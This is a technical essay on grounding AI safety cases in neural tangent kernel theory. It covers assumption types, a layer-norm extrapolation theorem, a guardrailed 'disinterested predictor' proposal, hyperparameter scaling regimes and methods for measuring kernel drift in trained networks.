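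2. Substitution moves a claim from one object to an equivalent one, here from the real controller to the ideal network of the theory. The regime premise is the side-claim that permits the exchange.
3. Calculation or proof establishes that the ideal network stays below 24 volts. This is the theorem.

The remaining two blocks test the regime premise. Decomposition splits the premise into one smaller claim for each condition of the theorem, and evidence incorporation attaches a measurement or a record to each of those claims.

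*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) defines substitution more loosely, as a move between similar objects. This definition fits neural networks better, since a finite network is never equivalent to an infinite one, but the side-claim then has to state in what respect the two are similar and how closely. Test results also need side-claims. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of a company that has successfully tested its emergency protocol for taking down a dangerous system. The test supports the safety case only with a side-claim that it represented real conditions. Likewise, a kernel measurement on a small copy of a network needs a side-claim that the copy behaves like the original.

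Writers tend to leave out side-claims. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* often omits them for brevity, but notes that a real application would have to spell them out. Where a step lacks support, *Assurance 2.0* (2020) suggests adding a side-claim that reads "something missing here" and leaving it without evidence as a standing reminder of the gap. Writers should do this for any untested regime premise.

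Feakins and colleagues criticise current AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of deployment and neglecting the decisions that came before it. This matters particularly for theory-based arguments, because the developer sets the initial weights, learning rate and optimizer before training begins. A developer who hasn't written down the regime premise by then may not keep the records needed to check it.

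### Finding the conditions

Papers rarely state all their conditions in the theorem itself. Some stand in a list of general assumptions, some in an appendix on how the network is set up, and some in an older theorem that the proof relies on. These are the kinds to look for:

| Condition | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Limits | Which quantities go to infinity or zero, in what order, and what stays fixed meanwhile? |
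| Weight scaling | How do the weights and learning rates depend on width? |
| Optimizer | Does the proof cover the one the developer used, at the step size the developer used? |
| Loss | Is it the squared loss, cross-entropy or something else, such as a reward? |
| Initialization | Does training start from random weights or from an earlier model? |
| Data distribution | Is the dataset fixed? Does the conclusion cover inputs unlike the training data? |
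| Length of training | Does the result hold for a few steps, for a bounded time or only at convergence? |

The theory's conclusion also needs checking, because a result may hold only on average over random initial weights, or only for most inputs, while the safety claim is about one network and its worst input.

### Three kinds of assumption

Different conditions need different evidence. In *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, the philosopher Alan Musgrave (1981) responded to Milton Friedman's claim that the more significant a theory is, the more unrealistic its assumptions are. Musgrave thought Friedman had failed to distinguish three kinds of assumption.

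A negligibility assumption states that some factor has too little effect to matter, so the checker has to measure that effect on the quantity the safety claim is about. A domain assumption states where the theory applies, so the checker has to show that the system lies inside that domain, often just by reading the code or the training record. A heuristic assumption makes the theory simpler to develop. No fact about the system can justify it, so the argument needs either a version of the result that doesn't use the assumption or independent evidence that the conclusion holds when the assumption is false.

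"The width is infinite" can be any of the three kinds of assumption. One author may mean that finite width hardly changes the network's outputs, another that the theory covers only very wide networks, and a third that they can solve the infinite case and will add corrections later.

Musgrave conjectured that criticism can turn a negligibility assumption into a domain assumption and then into a mere heuristic, without anyone noticing. This would be serious in a safety argument. Suppose an author first claims that a network is close enough to the kernel limit. When experiments show its features changing, the author replies that the theory was meant for lazy networks, and later that it was only ever a simple model for building intuition. Each reply may be reasonable, but the safety claim has to be narrowed to match, because the argument no longer covers the original network after the first reply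 and covers no real network after the second.

*Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions* (Hindriks, 2005) applies a revised version of the scheme to real economic models. It replaces the category of heuristic assumptions with tractability assumptions, which a theorist adopts because the problem is too hard without them. Its cases show that the type of an assumption can depend on who makes it. For example, the economist Robert Hall assumed that productivity grows at a constant rate apart from random variation. This was a negligibility assumption for Hall, who thought productivity shocks mattered little to booms and recessions, but it could only be a tractability assumption for economists who think such shocks drive them.

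Hindriks also describes how a simplification can produce a finding. Robert Solow assumed perfect competition because his measure of productivity growth would otherwise have required data on costs that nobody could observe. Productivity measured this way rose in booms and fell in recessions, and Hall later attributed at least part of this pattern to the assumption. Similarly, features stay fixed in the NTK limit because of the scaling, so this result is not evidence about real networks.

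### First example: the layer-norm theorem

In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) used the NTK to study how networks behave on inputs far from their training data. Their motivating example is also a robot arm, whose controller is a network that sets voltages from camera images. If the network receives an image with brighter pixels than any it was trained on and responds with an extreme output, the arm becomes dangerous. They asked whether layer normalization, or layer norm, prevents such outputs. For each input, a layer norm takes the activations in one layer, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation.

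Ziomek and colleagues' theorems concern infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence. Without a layer norm, there is always some training set for which the network's output, averaged over random initial weights, grows without limit as the input moves away from the data. With a single layer norm anywhere in the network, this average stays within a finite bound for every input, whatever the training set. They describe the result as "a certificate of safety for critical tasks".

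The reason lies in the kernel regression formula, which makes the average output a weighted sum over the training examples:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ)

The coefficients αᵢ depend on the training data and the kernel but not on the new input x. In a network without a layer norm, Θ(x, xᵢ) can grow with the size of x. A layer norm keeps Θ(x, x) below some constant C for every x, so Θ(x, xᵢ) stays between −C and C by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The output therefore can't exceed C Σᵢ |αᵢ| in absolute value, however large x is.

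Written out for the robot arm, the argument has these premises:

| Premise | Kind | Measurable today? |
|---|---|---|
| The layers are fully connected, with a layer norm and a suitable nonlinear function | Domain | Yes, from the code |
| Training used the squared loss, small gradient descent steps and random initial weights of the right scale | Domain | Yes, from the training record |
| The kernel has no zero eigenvalue on the training data | Domain | Yes for small datasets, in part for large ones |
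| Training came close enough to convergence | Negligibility | In part: the remaining error is known only at the training inputs |
| Finite width makes little difference at the inputs somebody tests | Negligibility | Yes, at those inputs |
| Finite width makes little difference at all other inputs | Negligibility | No |
| The deployed network behaves like the average over initial weights | Negligibility | In part, by training several copies |
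| An output within the bound is safe | Safety link | In part: the arm's voltage limit is measurable, but not every situation it will meet |

The weakest premise is that the network is wide enough for untested inputs. The proof relies on a 2019 theorem by Lee and colleagues that covers only inputs of bounded size. Ziomek and colleagues remove this restriction by pointing out that, for any particular input, one can choose a network wide enough for the limit to apply. But the required width grows with the square of the input's size, so an input ten times as large needs a network about a hundred times as wide. For a network of fixed width, the argument therefore no longer applies beyond some distance from the data, even though very distant inputs are the ones the theorem is supposed to make safe.

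In their experiments on three toy problems, the outputs of networks with a layer norm levelled off outside the training range, while those of ordinary networks kept growing. In a test on proteins larger than any in the training set, networks with a layer norm had an R² of 0.50 (1 would be perfect prediction) and an ordinary network had 0.31. These networks had hidden layers of only 128 neurons and trained with Adam instead of plain gradient descent, and the paper plots the kernel only at initialization. The experiments are good evidence that a layer norm stabilizes outputs in the settings they cover, but they are not evidence that the kernel stayed fixed, so they do not support the regime premise or extend the guarantee to other inputs.

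A simpler argument, which needs no kernel theory, can bound the output of one trained network of this type. After a layer norm, a layer of 128 activations has length at most √128, or about 11.3. If each of the two layers that follow can stretch a vector by at most a factor of 3, the output cannot exceed about 102, plus whatever the constant terms in those layers add. Anyone with the weights can calculate this bound. The NTK theorem is needed to claim, before anyone has seen the weights, that every network trained this way will be bounded. Ziomek and colleagues proved that this broader claim requires assumptions about training, because some weights fit the training data perfectly and still give arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere. A safety case that needs a bound only for one trained network can drop the regime premise.

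In either case, the step from a bounded output to a safe one still has to be checked. A finite bound may be far above the voltage the arm can take, and the theorem's bound increases as the dataset grows or the kernel's smallest eigenvalue approaches zero. A bounded output can also be wrong because, as Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge, the right response to a distant input on some problems is to continue a trend.

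### Second example: the disinterested predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI system that estimates the probability of statements and has no goals of its own. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior for a fixed dataset. The predictor is "disinterested" because its training must not reward it for what happens after someone uses its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if, by the predictor's own estimates, releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by at least a set threshold compared with staying silent.

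The simpler of the paper's two safety results applies in the limit of unlimited training and assumes two things. The first is that the predictor converges to the posterior. The second, guardrail adequacy, is that a system using the exact posterior behind the guardrail would keep the total added risk below a safe level over its whole deployment. If both hold, the real system's added risk also ends up below that level.

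Bengio and colleagues assume the convergence without proving it. They assume only a weak form, in which the errors vanish on all but a shrinking share of the questions that come up in use. A dangerous error could lie in that share, and they acknowledge that a predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some rare questions.

Guardrail adequacy is essentially the condition that the ideal system is safe, so it contains much of the argument's safety content. It does not follow from the guardrail's rule for single answers. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and each answer raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01. Every answer passes, but if the increases add up, a thousand answers raise the log-odds by 10, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues state that a developer must check or assume guardrail adequacy separately for each harm and each kind of deployment.

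Their main theorem drops the requirement of unlimited training and adds a structural condition. It sorts all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss and bounds the probability that training yields a dangerous one:

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. The proof takes only a few lines because most of the result follows directly from the structural condition that a finite C_bad exists. But a finite C_bad is not enough for safety. If R_shell is one in a million, a C_bad of 100 gives a bound of one in 10,000, while a C_bad of a million gives a bound of 1, which offers no protection.

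This has the same form as the volume arguments that treat training as random sampling, except that C_bad allows for training to favour dangerous predictors more than random sampling would. Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each user. If each error had a probability of 1% and all were independent, the probability of all 10,000 errors would be 10^(−20,000). They present this only as an illustration, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. If one learned feature caused the guardrail to misjudge all these conversations in the same way, the probability could be close to 1%.

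Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because no training signal points towards harm. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident if those predictors shared some property that the optimizer responds to. They suggest testing for this by taking predictors with similar loss, choosing a group of them to stand in for the dangerous ones, and checking whether gradients or other quantities available to the optimizer predict which predictors are in that group.

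| Premise | Part of the argument | Measurable today? |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit training signal depends on the effects of released answers | Regime premise | Yes, from the training code |
| The predictor interprets questions as intended | Regime premise | In part, with paraphrases, translations and contradictions |
| The predictor converges to the posterior | Regime premise | In part, on problems small enough to compute the posterior |
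| The guardrail is adequate over a whole deployment | Regime premise | No, because it depends on a posterior that nobody can compute |
| R_shell is small | Regime premise | In part: a search can refute it but cannot confirm it |
| C_bad is small | Regime premise | In part: tests can give warning signs but not its value |
| The posterior recognizes the relevant dangers, and the specified harm is the right one | Safety link | No |

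In Musgrave's terms, the ban on explicit training signals is a domain assumption. Convergence becomes a negligibility assumption when someone applies the limit result to a predictor with finite training, because the argument then depends on the remaining error being too small to matter.

The design is still a set of requirements, without a finished algorithm for preparing the data, so there is no system yet on which to run these checks. Bengio and colleagues offer the limit result as a fallback for readers who doubt the structural condition. This result removes the need to estimate R_shell and C_bad, but it describes a predictor after unlimited training, so a developer who relies on it has to show that the predictor they plan to deploy is close enough to that limit.

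## Predicting the regime from width, scale, depth and learning rate

The easiest test of a premise about a network's training regime uses only the settings that the developer chose before training. Theory and experiments let us estimate from these settings how far the network's kernel and features will move, at best to within an order of magnitude. That is often enough to rule the premise out or to show that it is worth checking with a proper measurement.

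### The output scale

Chizat and colleagues made models lazy by multiplying their output by a large constant α, the output scale, so that the model predicts αf(x) instead of f(x). They also divided the loss by α², which keeps the speed of training about the same for every large α.

Suppose the prediction starts at zero and must move by about 1 to fit the targets. The weights then must move by only about 1/α, and the gradient changes roughly in proportion to that distance. Making α 100 times larger therefore reduces the kernel's drift by a factor of about 100, although the network still fits the same data.

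For the squared loss, Chizat and colleagues condense this reasoning into one number:

κ = ‖αf₀(X) − Y‖ · ‖D²f₀‖ / (α‖Df₀‖²)

The first factor is the initial error. Df₀ and D²f₀ are the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights before training. Training is lazy over a moderate number of steps if κ is far below 1, but it can also be lazy when κ is large.

The size of the initial weights can set the output scale α even when the code has no explicit multiplier. In a ReLU network with q layers of weights and no bias terms, multiplying every initial weight by λ has the same effect as multiplying α by λ^q. Doubling the initial weights of such a network with five layers raises its scale 32-fold, which makes it lazier as long as the output still starts near zero.

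### Where the crossover lies

In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2020), Geiger, Spigler and colleagues measured how large α has to be for training to be lazy. They used fully connected networks with the NTK's factor of 1/√n in each layer, subtracted the initial output so that predictions started at zero, and varied α over 11 orders of magnitude. Most of the networks had three hidden layers and learned to sort 10,000 pictures of clothing into two classes. Networks of different widths switched between feature and lazy training at different values of α, but always at about the same value of α√n, so the crossover value of α falls as 1/√n.

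Their explanation, which they call heuristic, compares two timescales. A lazy network fits its data in a time of about 1, in suitable units, whatever its width. The input to each hidden neuron changes at a rate of about 1/(α√n), so it takes a time of about α√n to change substantially. If α√n is large, training ends before the features change much. If α√n is small, the features start to change before the network has fitted the data, and the rest of the fitting happens through that change.

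In the lazy regime, the relative kernel drift fell as 1/(α√n). In the feature-learning regime, it grew roughly as (α√n)^(−1.3) as α√n decreased, so the final kernel could be many times larger than the initial one. Good accuracy is weak evidence about the regime, because fully connected networks usually had lower test error when lazy, while a convolutional network trained with Adam on CIFAR-10 did better when it learned features.

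For a network of width 10,000, the square root of the width is 100, so the crossover scale is of order 1/100, or 0.01. At scale 1, the network is well within the lazy regime, and the predicted kernel drift is of order 1/(1 × 100), or 1%. At scale 0.01, the same network would be at the crossover, with a drift comparable in size to the kernel itself.

This estimate leaves out at least three things:

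- **Constants.** The law shows how drift changes with width and scale but not its absolute size, which also depends on the architecture and the data. One measurement can fix the constant: a drift of 20% at width 1,000 would imply about 6% at width 10,000 with otherwise equal settings. The power of the width is also uncertain. In their 2019 experiments, Lee and colleagues saw drift fall almost as fast as 1/n, which would make wide networks lazier than this estimate suggests. With the ReLU, Geiger and colleagues found an intermediate range where drift falls only as the square root of 1/α. If that slower rate held all the way from the crossover, the estimate of 1% would become 10%.
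- **Data size.** More data generally means that a network has to be wider before the lazy-regime laws apply. Geiger and colleagues had to cut their training set from 10,000 pictures to 1,000 to see the predicted effect of width on the variation between trained networks. An estimate from a small dataset may therefore be too low for a large one.
- **Training length.** Chizat and colleagues' bound on the gap between a network and its linearization grows with the square of the number of steps, so training ten times as long makes the bound 100 times looser. The growth disappears for losses such as the squared loss if the network can fit all its data and α is large enough. Geiger and colleagues stopped training once the network had classified every example correctly by a set margin. A developer who uses cross-entropy and keeps training after that point may see more drift than they did.

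### Why width alone does not decide the matter

The estimate of 1% assumes that α stays at 1 as the network grows. μP, the maximal-update scaling that Yang and Hu recommend, in effect shrinks the output scale as 1/√n, which keeps α√n constant. Karkada describes the choices in between with a single exponent r. Starting from the NTK scaling, one sets α = n^(−r), where r = 0 gives the NTK and r = 1/2 gives μP. In an early training step the hidden features then move, relative to their size, by about n^(r − 1/2). With constants left out, that gives:

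| Exponent r | Output scale at width 10,000 | Feature movement at width 10,000 | Feature movement at width 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (NTK) | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1/4 | 0.1 | 10% | 3% |
| 1/2 (μP) | 0.01 | order of 100% | order of 100% |

The scaling in the middle row has a lazy limit at infinite width, but a network of width 10,000 with this scaling is far from that limit. Knowing which limit a scaling leads to is not enough to tell how close a finite network is to it.

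Calculating the scale requires the multipliers, initial weights and learning rates of all the layers. Under plain gradient descent, making a layer's multiplier ten times larger and its initial weights ten times smaller has exactly the same effect as raising its learning rate 100-fold. The scale may therefore not be 1 even if the code has no output multiplier.

The default settings of common software do not lie on Karkada's scale. In his experiments, a convolutional network with these settings became unstable at large width with a high learning rate, but trained stably at moderate widths and learning rates. He takes this stability as a hint that ordinary networks may behave much like μP networks.

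Depth can also undo the effect of width, so a network of any width can have an unpredictable kernel if it is deep enough. *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Hanin and Nica, 2019) studies fully connected ReLU networks with L layers of width n. For a single input, it considers the ratio of the average squared kernel to the square of the average kernel, with both averages taken over random initializations. This ratio is 1 if every initialization gives the same kernel, as the NTK limit requires. The paper proves that the ratio grows as exp(5L/n), up to constant factors. The exponential is 1.05 for 10 layers of width 1,000, but about 150 for 1,000 layers of that width.

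The kernel also moves more in deep networks. Hanin and Nica showed that its average relative change in the first step, on a single training example, is proportional to L²/(n·n₀) × exp(5L/n), where L is the depth, n is the width and n₀ is the number of input values. Going from 10 to 100 layers at width 1,000 multiplies this by about 160. They add that deep networks are hard to train unless L/n is fairly small, and conjecture that deep, wide networks have a trainable range in which they learn features weakly.

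The initial weights affect this result too. *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020) found that the kernel's randomness grew exponentially with L/n when the initial weights were large. With another initialization, the kernel approached its fixed limit as width grew, whatever the depth.

*Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that large language models are usually about 100 times as wide as they are deep. At that ratio, Hanin and Nica's exp(5L/n) is near 1.05, so the depth-to-width ratio alone gives little reason to expect a random kernel. But their formula is for plain networks, and transformers need a different analysis because their layers are connected differently.

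### Lazy layers in transformers

A transformer is a stack of residual blocks. Each block computes something from a running vector h and adds the result back to it:

h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + L^(−p) F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

The factor L^(−p) keeps the sum from growing too large as the number of layers L increases. Theory allows any exponent p from 0.5 to 1, but Dey and colleagues argue that only p = 1 lets every layer learn fully. They call a layer lazy with respect to some weights if, as the network grows, updating those weights has the same effect on the layer as on its linearization. Individual blocks can be lazy even if the features of the whole network change a great deal.

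Their simplest example is a block with two weights, F(h) = W₂W₁h. For the whole network to learn at a steady rate, each weight has to change by about L^(p−1) per step. The part of the block's update in which only one weight changes then has size L^(−p) × L^(p−1) = 1/L. The part in which both change, which the linearization leaves out, has size L^(−p) × L^(2p−2) = L^(p−2), which is L^(p−1) times the first part. With p = 1, the two parts stay comparable at any depth. With p = 0.5 and 100 layers, the second part is about a tenth of the first, and this ratio keeps shrinking as layers are added.

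Dey and colleagues tested the p = 1 settings, which they call CompleteP, on transformers with 2 to 128 layers. With CompleteP, the learning rate and initial weight size that worked best for a two-layer model also worked best for deeper ones. This is called hyperparameter transfer, and it means developers don't have to tune large models directly. Transfer failed with p = 0.5 and with μP, which in its original form adjusts only for width. For models with about 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings, CompleteP used 11.8% less computation than μP at the best shape and 34.4% less in a 179-layer model. For the same two shapes, p = 0.5 used 19.6% and 23.7% more than μP.

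These savings show that the depth setting matters, but not that laziness caused the difference. Dey and colleagues compared blocks with their linearizations only in the two-weight model, where the gap shrank as 1/√L for p = 0.5. For transformers, the claim that some layers are lazy rests on the theory.

Later work has mostly supported the choice of p = 1 while disputing the reasons for it. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, found that hyperparameters transferred across depth with both p = 0.5 and p = 1, and that their largest model did slightly better with p = 0.5. They note that the public code from Dey and colleagues set one of the optimizer's constants contrary to what Dey and colleagues' paper recommends, though it is unclear whether this explains the disagreement. Shigida, Hanin and Gromov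 (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, write that transfer at p = 1 appears uncontested, but that transfer at other values is "not a settled issue".

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*, trace part of the disagreement to the number of weight matrices in each block. A block with one matrix has no term in which two weights change together, so p = 0.5 is allowed. Blocks with two or more, as in transformers, need p = 1 to keep all the terms comparable in size. Their tests on small language models favoured p = 1. Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GQA-μP*, reach the same depth rule without using laziness, by requiring each layer's weight updates to have the right size. Pot, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers*, extend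 the rule to a family of optimizers that update each weight matrix as a whole rather than weight by weight. Their theory gives learning-rate transfer for p between 0.5 and 1 but complete feature learning only at p = 1. If the theory is right, a developer's success in transferring hyperparameters does not show that every layer is learning features.

*The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (Chizat, 2025) works out where the boundary lies for residual networks of other shapes. The boundary depends on each block's residual scale, which is the factor on the block multiplied by the initial size of its output-layer weights. In a network with L blocks, M hidden neurons per block and a running vector with D entries, the blocks stay fully nonlinear when the residual scale is at most of order √D/(LM). A larger residual scale makes each block lazy, meaning nearly linear in its own weights. The paper also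 proves that very deep residual networks behave as if they were infinitely wide, even with one hidden neuron per block, because randomness averages out across layers as well as within them. Whether the blocks are lazy in the infinite-width limit depends on the residual scale.

His analysis assumes that each layer starts from independent random weights. In that setting, *Correlated initialization of deep residual networks* (2026) notes that the initial randomness no longer averages out at exactly p = 0.5, so it calls the blocks there "locally linearized" instead of lazy.

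### When the developer does not publish the settings

People outside a company often know a model's width and depth but not its initial weights, learning rates or number of training steps. Width and depth are not enough to identify the regime, because the features of a network of width 10,000 could move by 1% or by 100%. An outsider can still calculate which settings a premise about the regime would require. For example, if an argument depends on kernel drift of about 1% at that width, the developer must have used something like the NTK scaling with an output scale of at least about 1. Until the developer confirms this, the premise is neither supported nor refuted.

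A statement that the developer used μP is more informative, because it gives a reason to expect features to move at any width. Chickering and colleagues report that developers have used μP for models with at least 13 billion parameters. But the statement may be wrong for some layers. Developers usually check a μP implementation by seeing whether activations change by similar amounts at different widths. In transformers with grouped-query attention, a common memory-saving design, Chickering and colleagues found that the original μP passed this check even though some weight updates were the wrong size. A layer's activations also move when earlier layers change, which can hide that its own weights are learning too slowly.

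The theory behind μP also makes assumptions about how closely weight updates line up with the activations they act on. Shigida and colleagues found that these assumptions fail in normalized transformers, which keep weights and activations at a fixed length. Pot and colleagues cite work by Kosson and others showing that in practical large-scale training the assumptions hold only briefly at the start. The use of μP is therefore better evidence about the first steps of training than about the finished model.

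To predict the regime properly, an outsider needs to know the multiplier, initial weight size and learning rate for each type of layer, as well as the factor on each residual block, the optimizer, the amount of data and the number of training steps. A developer whose safety case relies on the model being in a particular regime can publish these settings without releasing the weights.

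## Measuring linearization error and kernel drift

Anyone with saved copies of a network's weights (checkpoints) from the start and end of training can measure how far training departed from the lazy regime, instead of estimating it from the settings. Linearization error is the difference between the network's outputs and those of its first-order approximation, and kernel drift is the change in the empirical NTK between checkpoints.

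### How to run the test

1. Choose the inputs. The empirical NTK is a table over particular inputs, so a stable kernel on training images is no evidence about other images. The sample should include training data and the kind of inputs that the safety claim concerns, and it has to stay the same at every checkpoint.
2. Choose the output. A classifier has one output per class, and a language model has one for each possible next token. The best choice is the quantity in the safety claim, such as the difference between a model's scores for refusing and for complying.
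3. Choose the reference checkpoint. The NTK theorem is about random initial weights, so a test of its premise has to start from them. If nobody saved them, the developer may be able to regenerate them from the code and the random seed. An argument about fine-tuning can start from the pretrained weights instead, as *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) does in proving that the kernel stays stable in sufficiently wide networks.
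4. Compute the gradients. At each checkpoint, find the gradient of the chosen output with respect to all the weights, once for each input. With N inputs and p weights, these gradients form a table J with N rows and p columns, and the kernel is K = JJᵀ.
5. Compare the checkpoints, using the measures below.

Zhao notes that the empirical kernel depends on the network's parameterization as well as on the inputs and weights. The gradients should therefore be taken with respect to the weights that the optimizer adjusted. If the layers had different learning rates, each layer's contribution to K needs to be multiplied by that layer's rate. Adam rescales each weight's step, so JJᵀ only roughly describes its updates. Linearization error avoids this problem because it uses the weights that training reached, whichever optimizer produced them.

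### What each measure tells the checker

The linearization error at an input x is the gap between the trained network's output and the value that the Taylor expansion around the reference weights gives for it:

E(x) = |fₜ(x) − f₀(x) − ∇f₀(x) · (θₜ − θ₀)|

Dividing the linearization error by |fₜ(x) − f₀(x)| makes it relative to the change that training produced. If training moved an output from 0 to 1 and the expansion gives 0.95, the relative error is 5%.

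Relative kernel change is ‖Kₜ − K₀‖ / ‖K₀‖, where ‖K‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A kernel that doubles in size has a relative change of 1 even if its pattern stays the same. To separate pattern from size, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, defined the kernel distance:

S(K₀, Kₜ) = 1 − ⟨K₀, Kₜ⟩ / (‖K₀‖ ‖Kₜ‖)

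Here ⟨K₀, Kₜ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the tables, so S is 0 when one is a positive multiple of the other. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a related score that subtracts averages first. Kernel velocity is the distance between two nearby checkpoints divided by the training time between them. Fort and colleagues used a spacing of 0.4 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.

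An example with two inputs shows how the measures differ. The initial kernel K₀ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), so a step that corrects the output on one input moves the other output half as far in the same direction. Suppose training either doubles every entry or flips the signs of the two off-diagonal entries.

| | Initial kernel | Entries doubled | Signs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | (4, 2) and (2, 4) | (2, −1) and (−1, 2) |
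| Relative kernel change | 0 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Kernel distance | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Eigenvalues | 3 and 1 | 6 and 2 | 3 and 1 |
| Prediction at input 2 after learning the value 1 at input 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The norm of K₀ is √10. Flipping the signs changes two entries by 2 each, so the difference has norm √8, and the relative change is √8/√10 ≈ 0.89. The flipped matrix also has norm √10, and the products of matching entries sum to 4 − 1 − 1 + 4 = 6, so the cosine distance is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4.

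The last row uses the kernel regression formula and assumes the outputs start at zero. Doubling the kernel doesn't change the prediction, because the factor cancels, but it doubles the speed of learning and can make training unstable. Gradient descent on the squared loss diverges when the learning rate times the largest eigenvalue exceeds 2. At a learning rate of 0.4, this product is 1.2 for the initial kernel and 2.4 for the doubled one. Flipping the signs keeps the eigenvalues the same but reverses the sign of the prediction at the second input, so checking only the eigenvalues would miss the change.

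| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Linearization error | Does the first-order approximation still give the network's outputs? |
| Relative kernel change | Has the effect of a training step changed in size or in pattern? |
| Kernel distance | Has the pattern changed, whatever happened to the size? |
| Kernel velocity | How fast is the pattern changing at this point in training? |
| Accuracy gap to a linearized twin | How much worse does the network do if it can train only as a linear model? |

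An argument about the function that training finally reaches depends mostly on the kernel distance. An argument about stability or early stopping also depends on the size of the kernel.

Small kernel distances are easy to underrate because S grows with the square of the angle. A distance of 0.01 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees and a relative change of about 14%, even if the norm stays the same, so it fails a requirement that the kernel change by at most 1%. If a report gives both S and the ratio of norms r = ‖Kₜ‖/‖K₀‖, readers can calculate the relative change as √(r² − 2r(1 − S) + 1).

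### How kernels changed in trained image classifiers

Fort and colleagues made these measurements mainly on ResNet20, a 20-layer residual network, as it learned CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100. They compared the kernel at many pairs of times during training. It changed rapidly in the first few epochs, then at a slower, steady speed that never fell to zero. The same pattern appeared when they kept the learning rate constant, so the common practice of lowering the learning rate late in training does not fully explain the slowdown.

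They then asked when the kernel became useful. They trained the network normally up to some epoch, linearized it around the weights it had reached, and trained only the linearized version from there. Linearizing at epoch 3 or 4 cut the error by at least a factor of three compared with linearizing at epoch 0, which uses the kernel of the random initial network. When linearized after 30 to 90 epochs, the network did about as well as one trained normally for all 200. Fort and colleagues chose when to stop the linearized training by its test error, so these results are slightly biased in the kernel's favour.

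The NTK limit requires very wide networks and very small training steps, and violating either condition could have caused the early gap. To test whether step size alone explained it, Fort and colleagues compared linearized training with ordinary training at a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.1. Ordinary training still did better when the switch to linearized training came in the first few epochs, so large steps were not the only reason the kernel theory failed. The advantage disappeared when the switch came later.

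The early epochs also determined where training would end. Fort and colleagues copied a partly trained network and trained the two copies with the data in different orders. Copies made in the first two or three epochs usually ended in separate regions of low loss, with a barrier of higher error between them. Copies made later ended in the same region. The barrier disappeared at about the time the kernel began to change more slowly.

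For these networks, the premise that the initial kernel governs training is false. An argument could instead use the kernel from a few epochs into training, but the data has already changed that kernel, so it can't be calculated from the architecture alone. Nobody could then use the argument to predict the result before training.

*On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that the kernel theory is also inaccurate for the slower phase. Zhou and colleagues took reference checkpoints at steps 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 and measured how far the kernel moved from each. Every distance rose and then levelled off, which suggests that the kernel kept moving within a narrow cone of directions. They also switched networks to linearized training at different times and stopped all of them at step 10,000. Test accuracy was generally higher the later they switched,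 especially after step 2,000, so ordinary training was still improving accuracy more than training with a fixed kernel did. They also report a case with no clear division into two phases, so a checker can't assume that a new network will follow the two-phase pattern.

Their results also show a weakness of kernel velocity. In the later phase, the distance between neighbouring checkpoints had the same upper limit regardless of the time between them. If the distance stays the same while the interval grows, the velocity falls. A velocity is therefore meaningful only together with the checkpoint spacing used to measure it, and multiplying it by the length of training does not give the total drift.

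The early phase can be very short. A follow-up, *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reports that the kernel of a ResNet-20 went from changing quickly to changing slowly somewhere between steps 100 and 500. In a VGG-16, another image classifier, a tiny disturbance to the weights before about step 2,500 clearly changed the final network, whereas later disturbances had much less effect. A developer who saves the first checkpoint after several thousand steps can still measure total drift if the initial weights are available, but can't tell when it happened. Checkpoints should therefore be closest together at the start.

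### Comparing a network with its linearized twin

A linearized twin starts from the same weights as the network but trains as a linear model, with its gradients fixed at their initial values. In the comments under *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, interstice cited accuracy gaps that match results in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (Samarin, Roth and Belius, 2020). Those results are for networks much wider than usual. The study widened two well-known image classifiers, LeNet to as much as 60 times its standard width and the much larger AlexNet to as much as four times. The table gives the test accuracies at the standard and greatest widths, with the gaps in percentage points.

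| Network and data | Standard width: ordinary | Standard width: linearized | Gap | Greatest width: ordinary | Greatest width: linearized | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet on digits | 99.2% | 93.2% | 6.0 | 99.4% | 98.9% | 0.5 |
| LeNet on CIFAR-10 | 62.5% | 42.3% | 20.2 | 78.8% | 65.6% | 13.2 |
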